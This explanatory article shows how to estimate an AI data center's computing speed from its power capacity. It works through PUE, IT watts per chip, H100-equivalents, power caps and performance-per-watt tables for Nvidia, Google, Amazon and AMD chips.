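# Estimating AI computing power from electricity: how chip generation and performance per watt change the answer

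## What a power figure says about the chips inside a data center

Estimating AI computing power from electricity means using the amount of electric power a data center can draw to estimate how much arithmetic it can perform. Outsiders use this method because they can often find out the power figure but seldom the computing capacity.

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the massively parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. A large AI data center houses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, along with ordinary processors, memory, network switches and cooling equipment. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research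 group that estimates how much AI hardware exists, where it is and who uses it.

Chips of different ages and makers get very different amounts of computing from the same electricity. Someone who knows a site's power but not its chips therefore has only part of the information needed to estimate its computing power.

### Why the megawatts come first

A single accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. A hundred thousand of them need 100 megawatts, not counting the servers around them or the cooling. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips the major makers had sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including overheads, which is close to the peak demand of New York State. An owner can store chips without using electricity but needs power to compute with them.

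Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI's methodology for its public database of AI data centers lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses or factories in satellite images: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch AI then estimates the power inside from the type, number and size of the cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and its model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the water flow in a permit document gave almost exactly the same number.

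That match is better than the method usually achieves. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The group once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center buildings have no obvious external fans.

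Generator permits can help in estimating a data center's power capacity. In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to carry the site's full load, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. Utilities, builders and the companies themselves also publish power figures. Epoch AI had six sources for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, and their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

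None of this evidence identifies the chips directly. Epoch AI lacks specific hardware details for most of the sites it covers, and its database marks each chip type and quantity as either a company disclosure or an estimate. Even at Abilene, it lists both the type and quantity of a batch of 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips from May 2026 as estimates. Companies' own announcements often don't identify the chips either. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that no other leading AI developer had disclosed its capacity over time this way. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, July 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a site of that size, switched part of it on and stocked it only with domestic chips, a description that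 could cover any of several generations from Huawei alone.

Researchers who track national computing capacity have the most immediate use for better estimates. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published figures for China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count comes to more than 24 gigawatts for data centers of all kinds. Epoch AI's hardware research page, *AI chips*, uses trade records to show that about 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Estimates for single sites can test such totals. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used rooftop cooling towers in Inner Mongolia to estimate a number of Huawei chips, then checked that number against Huawei's estimated sales. A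 system's location is an imperfect guide to who uses it because customers can rent many of these systems remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. States may one day need such estimates too, if they agree to declare their AI chips to one another and want independent evidence for the declarations.

### Power, energy and the parts of a site

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. Data center power is usually measured in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power added up over time, so a site that draws 100 MW for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh).

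The number of chips a site can run at once depends on its power capacity, which is hard to infer from annual electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption at AI data centers is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A 100 MW site in that range would use roughly 526,000 to 701,000 MWh a year, compared with 876,000 MWh at constant full load. Dividing that use by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 60–80 MW, and treating this average as the site's capacity would miss 20–40% of the chips.

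Megawatt figures also differ in what they cover. Facility power is the most electricity the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power is the part available to servers, storage and networking equipment. Facility power divided by IT power is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). The PUE in company reports is ordinarily an average over a period and is usually a little lower. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 19.6 GW of facility power and 15.1 GW of IT power, a ratio of about 1.3. At that ratio, a data center reported as "130 MW" could have either 130 MW of IT power or 100 MW, depending on which figure the report used.

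OpenAI's disclosed figure of 1.9 GW has this ambiguity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% probability that it means IT power. One reason is that the other reading would give OpenAI computing speed equal to just over 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low compared with its central estimate of 1.74 million. It is a little circular to choose a definition because its result is plausible, but a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, which favors the IT reading.

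A chip's data sheet lists its thermal design power (TDP), the maker's rated maximum for the chip alone. This is roughly the most the chip can draw continuously, though actual draw varies with the workload. Nvidia's A100 has a TDP of 400 watts, but an installed A100 accounts for more than twice that because it also needs a share of the server's processors, memory and fans and of the network that links the servers. Counting chips therefore requires IT watts per chip, which is IT power divided by the number of accelerators.

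### How fast a chip computes

The speed of an AI chip is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, that it can carry out each second. The unit is FLOP/s, for floating-point operations per second. (Floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent.)

A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to represent each number. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, so a FLOP/s figure given without its precision can be off by a factor of two or four. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds because, to the best of its knowledge, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. The figures below also use 8-bit speeds. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its figure is its speed on 8-bit whole numbers.

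The speeds on data sheets need careful reading even at a fixed precision. Nvidia normally lists speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in suitably arranged data. This doubles the listed speed, but most workloads do not benefit from it. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, is rated at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without.

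The second of those numbers defines the common unit for comparing chips. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is a computing speed of 1,979 trillion (1.979 × 10¹⁵) operations per second at 8-bit precision without sparsity. Dividing a total in FLOP/s by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ converts it to H100e. Because the unit measures speed, 50,000 H100e could be 50,000 H100s, a smaller number of newer chips or a larger number of older ones.

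H100e is based on peak specifications, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cautions that real performance varies. The unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot when a finished model is answering users. Leaving them out can make a large difference. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

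Rated speed differs from the total number of operations performed, just as megawatts differ from megawatt-hours. A site rated at 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days if every chip ran at its rated peak throughout. The actual total would be lower, by an amount that depends on the software and on how busy the chips were. Power capacity therefore helps to bound a site's rated speed, but gives at most a ceiling on the work the owner has done with the machines.

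### From megawatts to FLOP/s

The estimate runs in a chain: from facility power to IT power, from IT power to the number of chips, and from the number of chips to their combined speed. For the first step, divide facility power by the peak PUE. Two short formulas cover the rest:

N = P / w

F = P × f / w

Here P is the site's IT power in watts, w is IT watts per chip, f is the speed of one chip in FLOP/s, N is the number of chips and F is their combined speed in FLOP/s. The second formula is the first multiplied by f. Its last part, f / w, is performance per watt, which is easier to read in H100e per megawatt of IT power. If a site holds several types of chip, each total is the sum of the results for each type, calculated from that type's share of the power.

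Both formulas assume that the owner has filled the available power with accelerators. A half-empty building has half as many chips as a full one with the same P.

Suppose a site with 100 MW of IT power holds only one type of chip, either the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, or the GPU in its GB200 servers, from the 2024 generation. Each GB200 module has two GPUs, and the count below is of GPUs, as it usually is in industry sources. The calculation takes server power per GPU from Epoch AI and adds 14% for other IT equipment. The speed of the GB200 GPU comes from the same source. The A100's speed comes from Epoch AI's sales data, which equate 226,324 chips with 71,362 H100e, or 0.315 H100e each.

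| | A100 | GB200-type GPU |
|---|---|---|
| IT watts per chip (w) | 926 | 2,090 |
| Chips in 100 MW (N) | about 108,000 | about 48,000 |
| Speed per chip (f) | 0.315 H100e | 2.53 H100e |
| Combined speed (F) | about 34,000 H100e | about 121,000 H100e |
| Performance per watt (f / w) | about 340 H100e per MW | about 1,210 H100e per MW |

At the same power, a site with GB200-type GPUs has fewer than half as many chips as a site with A100s but computes about 3.6 times as fast. Each GB200-type GPU uses 2.26 times the power of an A100 and does 8 times the arithmetic, and 8 divided by 2.26 is about 3.6. This ratio is the same for a site of any size, so measuring the power more precisely would narrow the estimate for either chip but not the gap between the two estimates, which only information about the chips can close.

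The comparison also shows that a site with more chips can have less computing power. An analyst who assumes old hardware will overstate the number of chips at a modern site and understate their combined computing power.

Even among the largest sites in operation, more power does not always mean more computing speed. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, has 1,037 MW of IT power and computing speed of 818,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100 equivalents. The Indiana campus has about 10% more power than Colossus 2 but 26% less computing speed. It ranks first in the world by power and third by speed.

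A single company's computing speed can also grow faster than its power use as it buys newer hardware. OpenAI's reported power grew about 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing speed grew roughly 17-fold. The 17-fold estimate depends on an assumption about which Nvidia chips OpenAI was using each year, because OpenAI disclosed its power in gigawatts.

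## Working out how much power each installed chip needs

Nvidia's H100 has a thermal design power (TDP) of 700 watts. But a data center needs about 1,450 watts of IT power for each installed H100, and the whole site may need about 2,000 watts per chip once cooling and electrical losses are included. Dividing a site's total power by the TDP can therefore give up to three times the actual number of chips. A better estimate starts with the site's total power and, at each step down to the chip, subtracts the power that goes to something else.

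### What a reported figure measures

A megawatt figure in a permit or press release may refer to facility power, IT power, backup-generator capacity or measured consumption. IT power can be divided directly by IT watts per chip. Facility power must first be divided by the peak PUE. Generator capacity can usually be treated as facility power, but at a site without full backup this gives too few chips. Measured consumption must be scaled up to capacity, because sites usually average 60–80% of it. A site that averages 70 MW probably has a capacity between 88 and 117 MW.

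A site can have several correct power figures. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a 150 MW site where the company runs about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Its five buildings have 60 main switchboards, each able to carry about 3 MW, or about 180 MW in total. Meta used to assume 2.5 MW of IT equipment per switchboard, which gives the nominal 150 MW, but planned on 2.7 MW for this cluster, or 162 MW in total. The "150 MW" is therefore close to IT power, and dividing it by a PUE of 1.2 would wrongly remove 25 MW. Adding up the ratings of the smaller electrical panels could overstate the power, because Meta's panels often have a higher combined rating than the switchboard above them.

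### From facility power to IT power

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence about the particular site. The higher value draws on an average of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute reports for data centers of at least 30 MW, and on an analyst firm's figure of 1.35 for a typical data center that rents out space. The largest companies have lower averages, such as Google's 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than these averages because cooling needs more power on hot days.

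Newer AI sites may fall below both defaults. Meta plans 2.7 MW for IT and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems per switchboard, which implies a PUE of about 1.11, although cooling can briefly need more than its share in summer. Nvidia gives a PUE of 1.25 for its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, and 1.1 for the next generation, Vera Rubin, whose racks can take cooling liquid as warm as 45°C and so need less chilling. Nvidia sells these systems, and its figures may assume favorable conditions. A facility drawing 100 MW has 71 MW for IT at a peak PUE of 1.4, 83 MW at 1.2 and 91 MW at 1.1.

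Some published power budgets subtract more than the facility overhead that PUE covers. In an example from Nvidia's developer blog, a 100 MW site loses 20 MW to facility overhead, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.25. The example then subtracts 10 MW for losses inside the racks and 10 MW for time lost to failures, restarts and saving training progress, which leaves 60 MW for AI work. An estimate of the number of installed chips should use the 80 MW left after facility overhead, because server ratings already include the losses inside the racks and chips waiting for a restart are still installed.

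### From IT power to a number of chips

In its September 2026 documentation, Epoch AI calculates server power per chip by dividing the power of the most common server for each Nvidia GPU by the number of GPUs inside. The DGX H100, for example, is rated at 10,200 W and holds eight GPUs, which gives 1,275 W per GPU. The figures for the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, come from the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work as one large server. Multiplying by an IT overhead of 1.14 adds the power used by equipment outside these servers, such as storage and the network that joins them.

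| GPU | Server power per GPU | IT watts per chip | GPUs in 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 812.5 W | 926 W | about 108,000 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 W | 1,453 W | about 69,000 |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | about 48,000 |
| GB300 | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | about 45,000 |

Epoch AI's figures imply 132 kW for a GB200 rack and 140 kW for a GB300 rack. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses slightly lower values of 120 kW and 135 kW, which would reduce server power per GPU by 9% for the GB200 and 4% for the GB300.

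The IT overhead is less certain. Epoch AI based the 1.14 on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, and it uses a range of 1.00 to 1.35 in its model of OpenAI's computing capacity. Meta's budget falls in the upper part of that range. It adds 24% to the power for the GPU racks, made up of 11% for the network between them, 10% for supporting servers and storage, and 3% for separate cooling racks. Meta's overhead is higher partly because it doubled the network bandwidth per GPU compared with Nvidia's reference design.

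Meta's planning figures can also be used to check the whole calculation. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that the site could hold 74,000 GB200s if each could use its full 1,200 W. That is 2,027 W per GPU if the site has 150 MW of IT power and 2,189 W if it has 162 MW. Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 W falls between the two. For H100s, they calculated that 108,000 would fit in 150 MW, or 1,389 W each, 4% below Epoch AI's figure. The totals are closer than the individual steps because Meta budgets less power than Epoch AI for the servers and more for everything around them.

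### Why published multipliers disagree

Analysts often skip the server data and multiply a chip's TDP by a single factor. Epoch AI alone has published factors of 1.82, 1.74 and 2.5. They differ because they are based on different servers and include the power used by different parts of the site.

The 1.82 is the ratio of server power to TDP for the H100, or 1,275 divided by 700. Epoch AI uses it in its older dataset of GPU clusters, where it multiplies the result by PUE and adds nothing for equipment outside the servers. The 1.74 is the ratio of IT power to TDP for the GB200, or 1,833 divided by 1,200, times an IT overhead of 1.14. Epoch AI applies it to chips from other makers for which it has no server figures. The 2.5 is the ratio of facility power to TDP, again for the GB200, and Epoch AI uses it to calculate its 30 GW total for all AI chips sold through 2025. Multiplying the 1.74 by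 a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 2.44, so the 2.5 is a rounded version of the same calculation.

| Multiply chip TDP by this to get | A100 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | 2.03 | 1.82 | 1.53 |
| IT power | 2.32 | 2.08 | 1.74 |
| Facility power at peak PUE 1.2 | 2.78 | 2.49 | 2.09 |
| Facility power at peak PUE 1.4 | 3.24 | 2.91 | 2.44 |

The factors fall from left to right because the rest of the server has grown more slowly than the GPU. Between the A100 and the GB200, TDP tripled from 400 to 1,200 W. The power for everything else in the server, per GPU, rose only from about 410 to 630 W. Liquid cooling probably helps as well. A DGX H100 contains 12 fan modules, and their power counts toward the server's, whereas Meta budgets only 289 W for the fans in a liquid-cooled rack of 36 GB200s that needs about 50 kW. (The separate cooling racks beside it need another 1.6 kW.)

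Suppose a permit shows that a site has 100 MW of facility power, its owner is not one of the largest cloud companies, and other evidence suggests that it uses H100s. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves 71.4 MW of IT power. Each H100 needs 1,275 × 1.14 = 1,453 W, so the site can run about 49,000 of them. Dividing 100 MW by the 700 W TDP would give 143,000. Multiplying the TDP by 2.5 first would give 57,000, which is still higher because the multiplier comes from a server with less overhead per chip.

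The estimate of 49,000 H100s depends on the assumed overheads. Changing the IT overhead from 1.14 to 1.00 would raise it to 56,000, while changing it to 1.35 would lower it to 41,000. Keeping the IT overhead at 1.14 but lowering the peak PUE to 1.2 would give 57,000.

### Rated power and measured power

The server figures above are ratings, and real servers usually draw less power. Nvidia notes that TDP is "not a prediction of observed workload power."

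*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power draw of one server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory, rated at 10.2 kW. The server's median draw was 7.9 kW while it trained a language model with 13 billion parameters. Its maximum draw was 8.48 kW, or 83% of the rating, in a test that loaded the GPUs and CPUs as heavily as possible. Training a small image classifier drew between 4.7 and 6.3 kW, depending on how many images the server processed at a time.

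*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in larger systems. It combined the Brookhaven data with measurements from a cloud company that trained models on up to 64 such servers. The highest average in any of the nine training jobs was 7.79 kW per server, 76% of the rating, and the highest single reading was 8.76 kW, or 86%. Using the rating as the actual draw produced errors of 27–37%. The two papers share the Brookhaven measurements, so they are not fully independent, but the cloud company's servers had different processors and more memory and still drew well under 10.2 kW.

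The number of chips at a site depends on whether the owner planned around the servers' rated power or their measured draw. Brookhaven used the rating. It supplied 70 kW to each rack of five servers, which have a combined rating of 51 kW, and Latif and colleagues concluded that a sixth would fit without using up the intended margin. An owner who planned around the highest measured draw of 8.76 kW could install about 57,000 H100s in the example above instead of 49,000. Estimates that use rated IT watts per chip therefore suit sites with cautious owners but give too few chips for sites planned more aggressively.

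The gap matters even more when the estimate starts from a meter reading. The Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW when idle, less than a quarter of its draw during language model training, so the same reading could come from some number of busy servers or about four times as many idle ones.

Measurements of Blackwell GPUs suggest that much of the gap between a server's rated and actual power comes from components other than the GPUs. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, recorded the power of single B200 and B300 GPUs in eight-GPU servers. The GPUs averaged 92–97% of TDP on a large vision transformer, which spends most of its time on big matrix multiplications, and 36–80% on other image models. A GPU can evidently run close to its TDP for as long as the work is heavy, but the other parts of a server rarely peak at the same time.

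Meta provisions less power for a rack than its components would need if they all reached their maximum together. For a rack of 36 GB200s with GPUs limited to 960 W, that maximum is 72 kW, but Meta provisions about 49 kW. When Ardestani and colleagues ran a language model on such a rack, they could raise the GPU limit to 1,020 W and still stay near the budget. For GPUs at the full 1,200 W, Meta would provision 56.2 kW per rack, or 1,561 W per GPU, which is 15% below Epoch AI's 1,833 W. The comparison is rough because Meta's racks differ from Nvidia's standard design, but a reduction of about 15% is close to what the H100 measurements would suggest.

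Even direct measurements can be inaccurate. Ardestani and colleagues found that the sensors in their racks' power supplies consistently read higher than an oscilloscope and the sensors at the electrical panels. They now use the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum.

### Running chips below their rated power

An owner can also fit more chips into the same megawatts by setting a power limit below the TDP. The chip then lowers its clock frequency to stay under the limit. Near the top of the frequency range, power rises faster than frequency, so a small cut in speed saves a lot of power. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) found that as the limit is lowered, energy efficiency rises and then falls, because memory and other parts need some power however slowly the chip runs. The best limit depends on the chip and the work.

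*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested H100s and H200s at power caps from 200 to 700 W. On large matrix multiplications, each 100 W increase in the cap above 500 W raised power by 17–20% but speed by only about 10%. Both chips were generally more efficient under tighter caps, but the H200 did badly at 200 W because its memory used too much of the available power. These tests used 64-bit numbers, so the exact percentages may not apply to 8-bit AI work.

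For a whole site, the question is which cap, c, gives the most total computing. A chip's speed and its IT watts now both depend on the cap, so the formula for combined speed becomes

F(c) = P × f(c) / w(c)

Lowering the cap c reduces both f and w, which is worthwhile as long as w falls by a larger percentage than f. Processors and network equipment still need nearly the same power, so w always falls by a smaller percentage than the cap does. The best cap for a site is therefore higher than the best cap for the chip alone.

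Before the hardware arrived, Ardestani and colleagues at Meta simulated large training runs to choose a power limit for the GB200. Cutting the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W would reduce a GPU's performance by 5%, and cutting it to 900 W would reduce it by 12%. The first cut has a small effect partly because the GPU's memory bandwidth stays constant down to about 1,000 W. At 800 W, bandwidth is 15% lower. They settled on 960 W, which reduced the power budget of a rack by 12% and each GPU's performance by about 4%. The site could then hold 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 and do about 11% more work, though network limits kept the number installed to around 83,000.

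Rated FLOP/s overstates this gain. The cap does not change the speed on the data sheet, so an estimate in H100e would show 16% more computing speed at Meta's site, in line with the extra GPUs, while the actual increase would be about 11%.

Nvidia now sells power-limited operation as a standard feature. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ready-made power settings introduced with the B200. Nvidia's current documentation describes MaxP, the highest power setting, and MaxQ, a fixed cap chosen for the best performance per watt. A third option, MaxLPS, uses software to monitor the GPUs and shift unused power between racks every few seconds. Nvidia says that MaxQ allows up to 30% more GPUs in a 500 MW facility.

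Nvidia's figures for MaxLPS are larger still. In tests with AI models answering users, Nvidia cut the power it sets aside for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kW without losing throughput, so the same power can supply 39% more racks. At 90 kW, each GPU needs 1,250 W of server power. Adding the same 257 W for other IT equipment gives about 1,510 W, so 100 MW of IT power would run about 66,000 GB200s instead of 48,000. Training allows smaller cuts because it keeps the GPUs closer to full power.

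An outside test found a smaller benefit from the fixed cap. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that on an AI agent workload, Nvidia's MaxQ profile cut power by 12%, raised output per unit of energy by 11%, and made responses take 3% longer. The result is close to Meta's, though the two measure different things.

The range is widest for the newest hardware. Nvidia lists a maximum of 227 kW for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, or about 3,150 W for each of its 72 GPUs. In the MaxLPS tests, the same type of rack started from an allocation of 136 kW and ended at 101 kW, or about 1,400 W per GPU. For planning, Nvidia gives an illustrative figure of 400 Rubin GPUs per megawatt at a PUE of 1.1, or 2,500 W each, and notes that testing is still in progress. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* relayed an unofficial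 report that Nvidia had raised the rating of the chip itself from 1.8 to 2.3 kW.

The chip type alone therefore doesn't determine the watts per chip. The B200 has a TDP of 1,000 W in the eight-GPU servers that Zand and colleagues tested, while the GPUs in GB200 racks can use 1,200 W. Power caps are set in software, so satellite images of the cooling equipment won't show them, and the owner can change them later. It is safer to calculate the number of chips twice, once at rated power and once at a plausible cap. For GB200s at Meta's cap of 960 W, 150 MW for 86,000 GPUs is about 1,740 W per GPU.

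### How accurate the power estimate is

All of these conversions start from a power figure that may be wrong. When that figure comes from counting cooling units, Epoch AI estimates IT power by dividing the units' combined capacity by a small overhead factor for heat from power supplies and lighting. The peak PUE then affects only the estimate of facility power, so an error in it does not change the estimated number of chips.

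The main uncertainty is the capacity of each cooling unit. Manufacturers' specifications indicate that it can be as much as twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Errors have been smaller at real sites where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, such as a known number of chips. The model's results there were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same cases, so errors at new sites could be larger, and the factor of 1.4 that covers about 80% of its estimates is a safer guide.

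If the 71.4 MW in the H100 example came from cooling equipment, this factor would put the true IT power between 51 and 100 MW, and the number of H100s between about 35,000 and 69,000, with a one-in-five chance that the power lay outside that range. Adding uncertainty about the IT overhead would increase the factor only from 1.4 to about 1.43, if the two errors are independent and roughly lognormal, meaning that they multiply the result up or down symmetrically. For a known type of chip at its rated power, a better power figure would therefore improve the estimate far more than a better overhead figure.

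Comparing several sources can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI compared its six estimates and judged 147 MW per building the most trustworthy.

Unused capacity always makes N = P / w overstate the number of chips. At Meta's site, some switchboards were nearly full while others had spare capacity, and Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance left 5–10% of the power unused. Moving the GPU racks to even out the load would have required re-laying much of the optical fiber between them.

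## Choosing a performance-per-watt figure for each chip

Converting IT power to computing speed requires a performance-per-watt figure for each chip type. These figures range from about 340 H100e per megawatt for the A100 (2020) to somewhere between 2,500 and 3,900 for Nvidia's Rubin generation (2026).

### The main chips compared

The power ratings and speeds in this table are the makers' published specifications unless marked otherwise. Speeds are peak rates without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second. Values marked ≈ depend on an estimated or unofficial power figure, and a dash means the maker has published no power rating.

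| Chip | TDP (W) | IT watts per chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | H100e per chip | Chips per MW | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 | 926 | 312 | 624 | 0.32 | 1,080 | 340 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 700 | 1,453 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 688 | 690 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,200 | 2,090 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 478 | 1,210 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,400 | 2,216 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 451 | 1,140 |
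| Nvidia Rubin | ≈1,800–2,300 | ≈2,270–3,590 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 8.84 | ≈280–440 | ≈2,460–3,890 |
| Google TPU v6e | – | – | 918 | 1,836 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Google TPU v7 | – | – | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2.33 | – | – |
| Google's TPU fleet (v5 and later) | – | – | – | – | – | – | ≈1,009 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | ≈871 | 667 | 1,299 | 0.66 | ≈1,150 | ≈754 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | – | – | 671 | 2,517 | 1.27 | – | – |
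| AMD MI300X | 750 | ≈1,310 | 1,307 | 2,615 | 1.32 | ≈770 | ≈1,010 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 | ≈2,440 | 2,517 | 5,033 | 2.54 | ≈410 | ≈1,040 |

Even the unmarked Nvidia rows include one uncertain input, the 14% that Epoch AI adds for IT equipment outside the servers. As that overhead goes from 0% to 35%, the ends of its range, the H100 figure falls from 780 to 580 and the GB200 figure from 1,380 to 1,020. The same overhead applies to each of these chips, so changing it raises or lowers all their figures together without changing their order.

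Power caps can matter as much as a change of chip. At Meta's limit of 960 W, which worked out to about 1,740 W of IT power per GPU, GB200s would provide about 1,450 H100e per megawatt on paper. With the tightest allocation from Nvidia's MaxLPS tests, they would provide about 1,680. The real gain is smaller than the paper figure suggests, as it was at Meta's site.

Rubin's range is wide because Nvidia's own power figures for it differ. Its speeds are those Nvidia published at launch in January 2026. The high power figure is the rack's 227 kW maximum plus 14% for other IT equipment. The low one is based on Nvidia's planning figure of 400 GPUs per megawatt, treating that as facility power and removing the cooling at a PUE of 1.1. The figure of about 2,460 is the one to use for a cautious lower bound on a Rubin site's speed.

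Google does not publish the power of its TPUs, so the best available figure is an average for the whole fleet. Epoch AI weighted each model from the fifth generation onward by its number of chips and their estimated power to get 1,009 H100e per megawatt. That is 7% above its figure of about 945 for the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI probably used at the end of 2025. The average includes older chips, so a building full of TPU v7s should do better. If the v7 is at least as efficient as the fleet, each one needs no more than about 2,310 W of IT power.

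The fleet figure will also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies many of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined speed of 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter while their combined speed doubled, so the average chip was about 20% faster. The new average of 2.5 H100e is slightly above the v7's 2.33, either because of rounding or because some of the chips were newer than the v7.

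Amazon has not published server power figures for Trainium2, so Epoch AI used data center evidence to estimate 871 W per chip. Epoch's model allows for an efficiency 15% lower or about 20% higher, which gives a range of roughly 640 to 910 H100e per megawatt. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would correspond to about 1.2 gigawatts and 920,000 H100e. Trainium3 is nearly twice as fast as Trainium2 at 8 bits, and would match the GB200 in performance per watt if each chip needed about 1,050 W of IT power.

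IT power in the AMD rows is TDP multiplied by 1.74, the GB200's ratio of IT power to TDP. This may overstate the MI300X's performance per watt, because the chip usually sits in eight-GPU servers much like the H100's. With the H100's ratio of 2.08, an MI300X would need 1,560 W, and its performance per watt would drop from about 1,010 to 850 H100e per megawatt. The choice of ratio matters most for Meta, because AMD chips made up about 20% of the computing speed it owned at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

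Epoch AI's estimates for large sites are a weak check on the table, because Epoch AI calculated the sites' speed from much the same chip figures. Its estimates come to about 1,175 H100e per megawatt for Colossus 2, between the GB300 and the GB200, and about 790 for Amazon's Indiana campus, close to the Trainium2 figure. The matches mostly reflect which chips Epoch AI assumed each site uses.

### Sparsity and superchips

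Using speeds from a data sheet can easily make an estimate wrong by a factor of two or four. One cause is Nvidia's "with sparsity" speeds, which are doubled and apply only when software has set two of every four neighboring values in a matrix to zero. If an analyst compares the GB200's sparse speed of 10,000 trillion operations per second with the H100's dense speed of 1,979 trillion, each GB200 appears equal to 5.05 H100e instead of 2.53. A 100 MW site would then appear to have 242,000 H100e instead of 121,000.

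Speeds listed with sparsity are usually divided by two to get the speed without it, as Epoch AI does for its 8-bit figures. This does not work for every listed speed. Nvidia lists the 4-bit speed of a GB300 as 20,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 15,000 without, so halving the larger number would give 10,000, which is a third too low.

Nvidia has also cut 8-bit integer (INT8) speed on the GB300 and Rubin to a small fraction of their 8-bit floating-point (FP8) speed. INT8 is the only 8-bit figure on the A100's data sheet, but using the INT8 figure for the newest chips will make an estimate of their computing power far too low.

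The other cause is the word "superchip", Nvidia's name for the GB200 module, which contains two GPUs. Industry sources use the name less precisely. In Epoch AI's experience, "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, and it compares sources each time to confirm the meaning.

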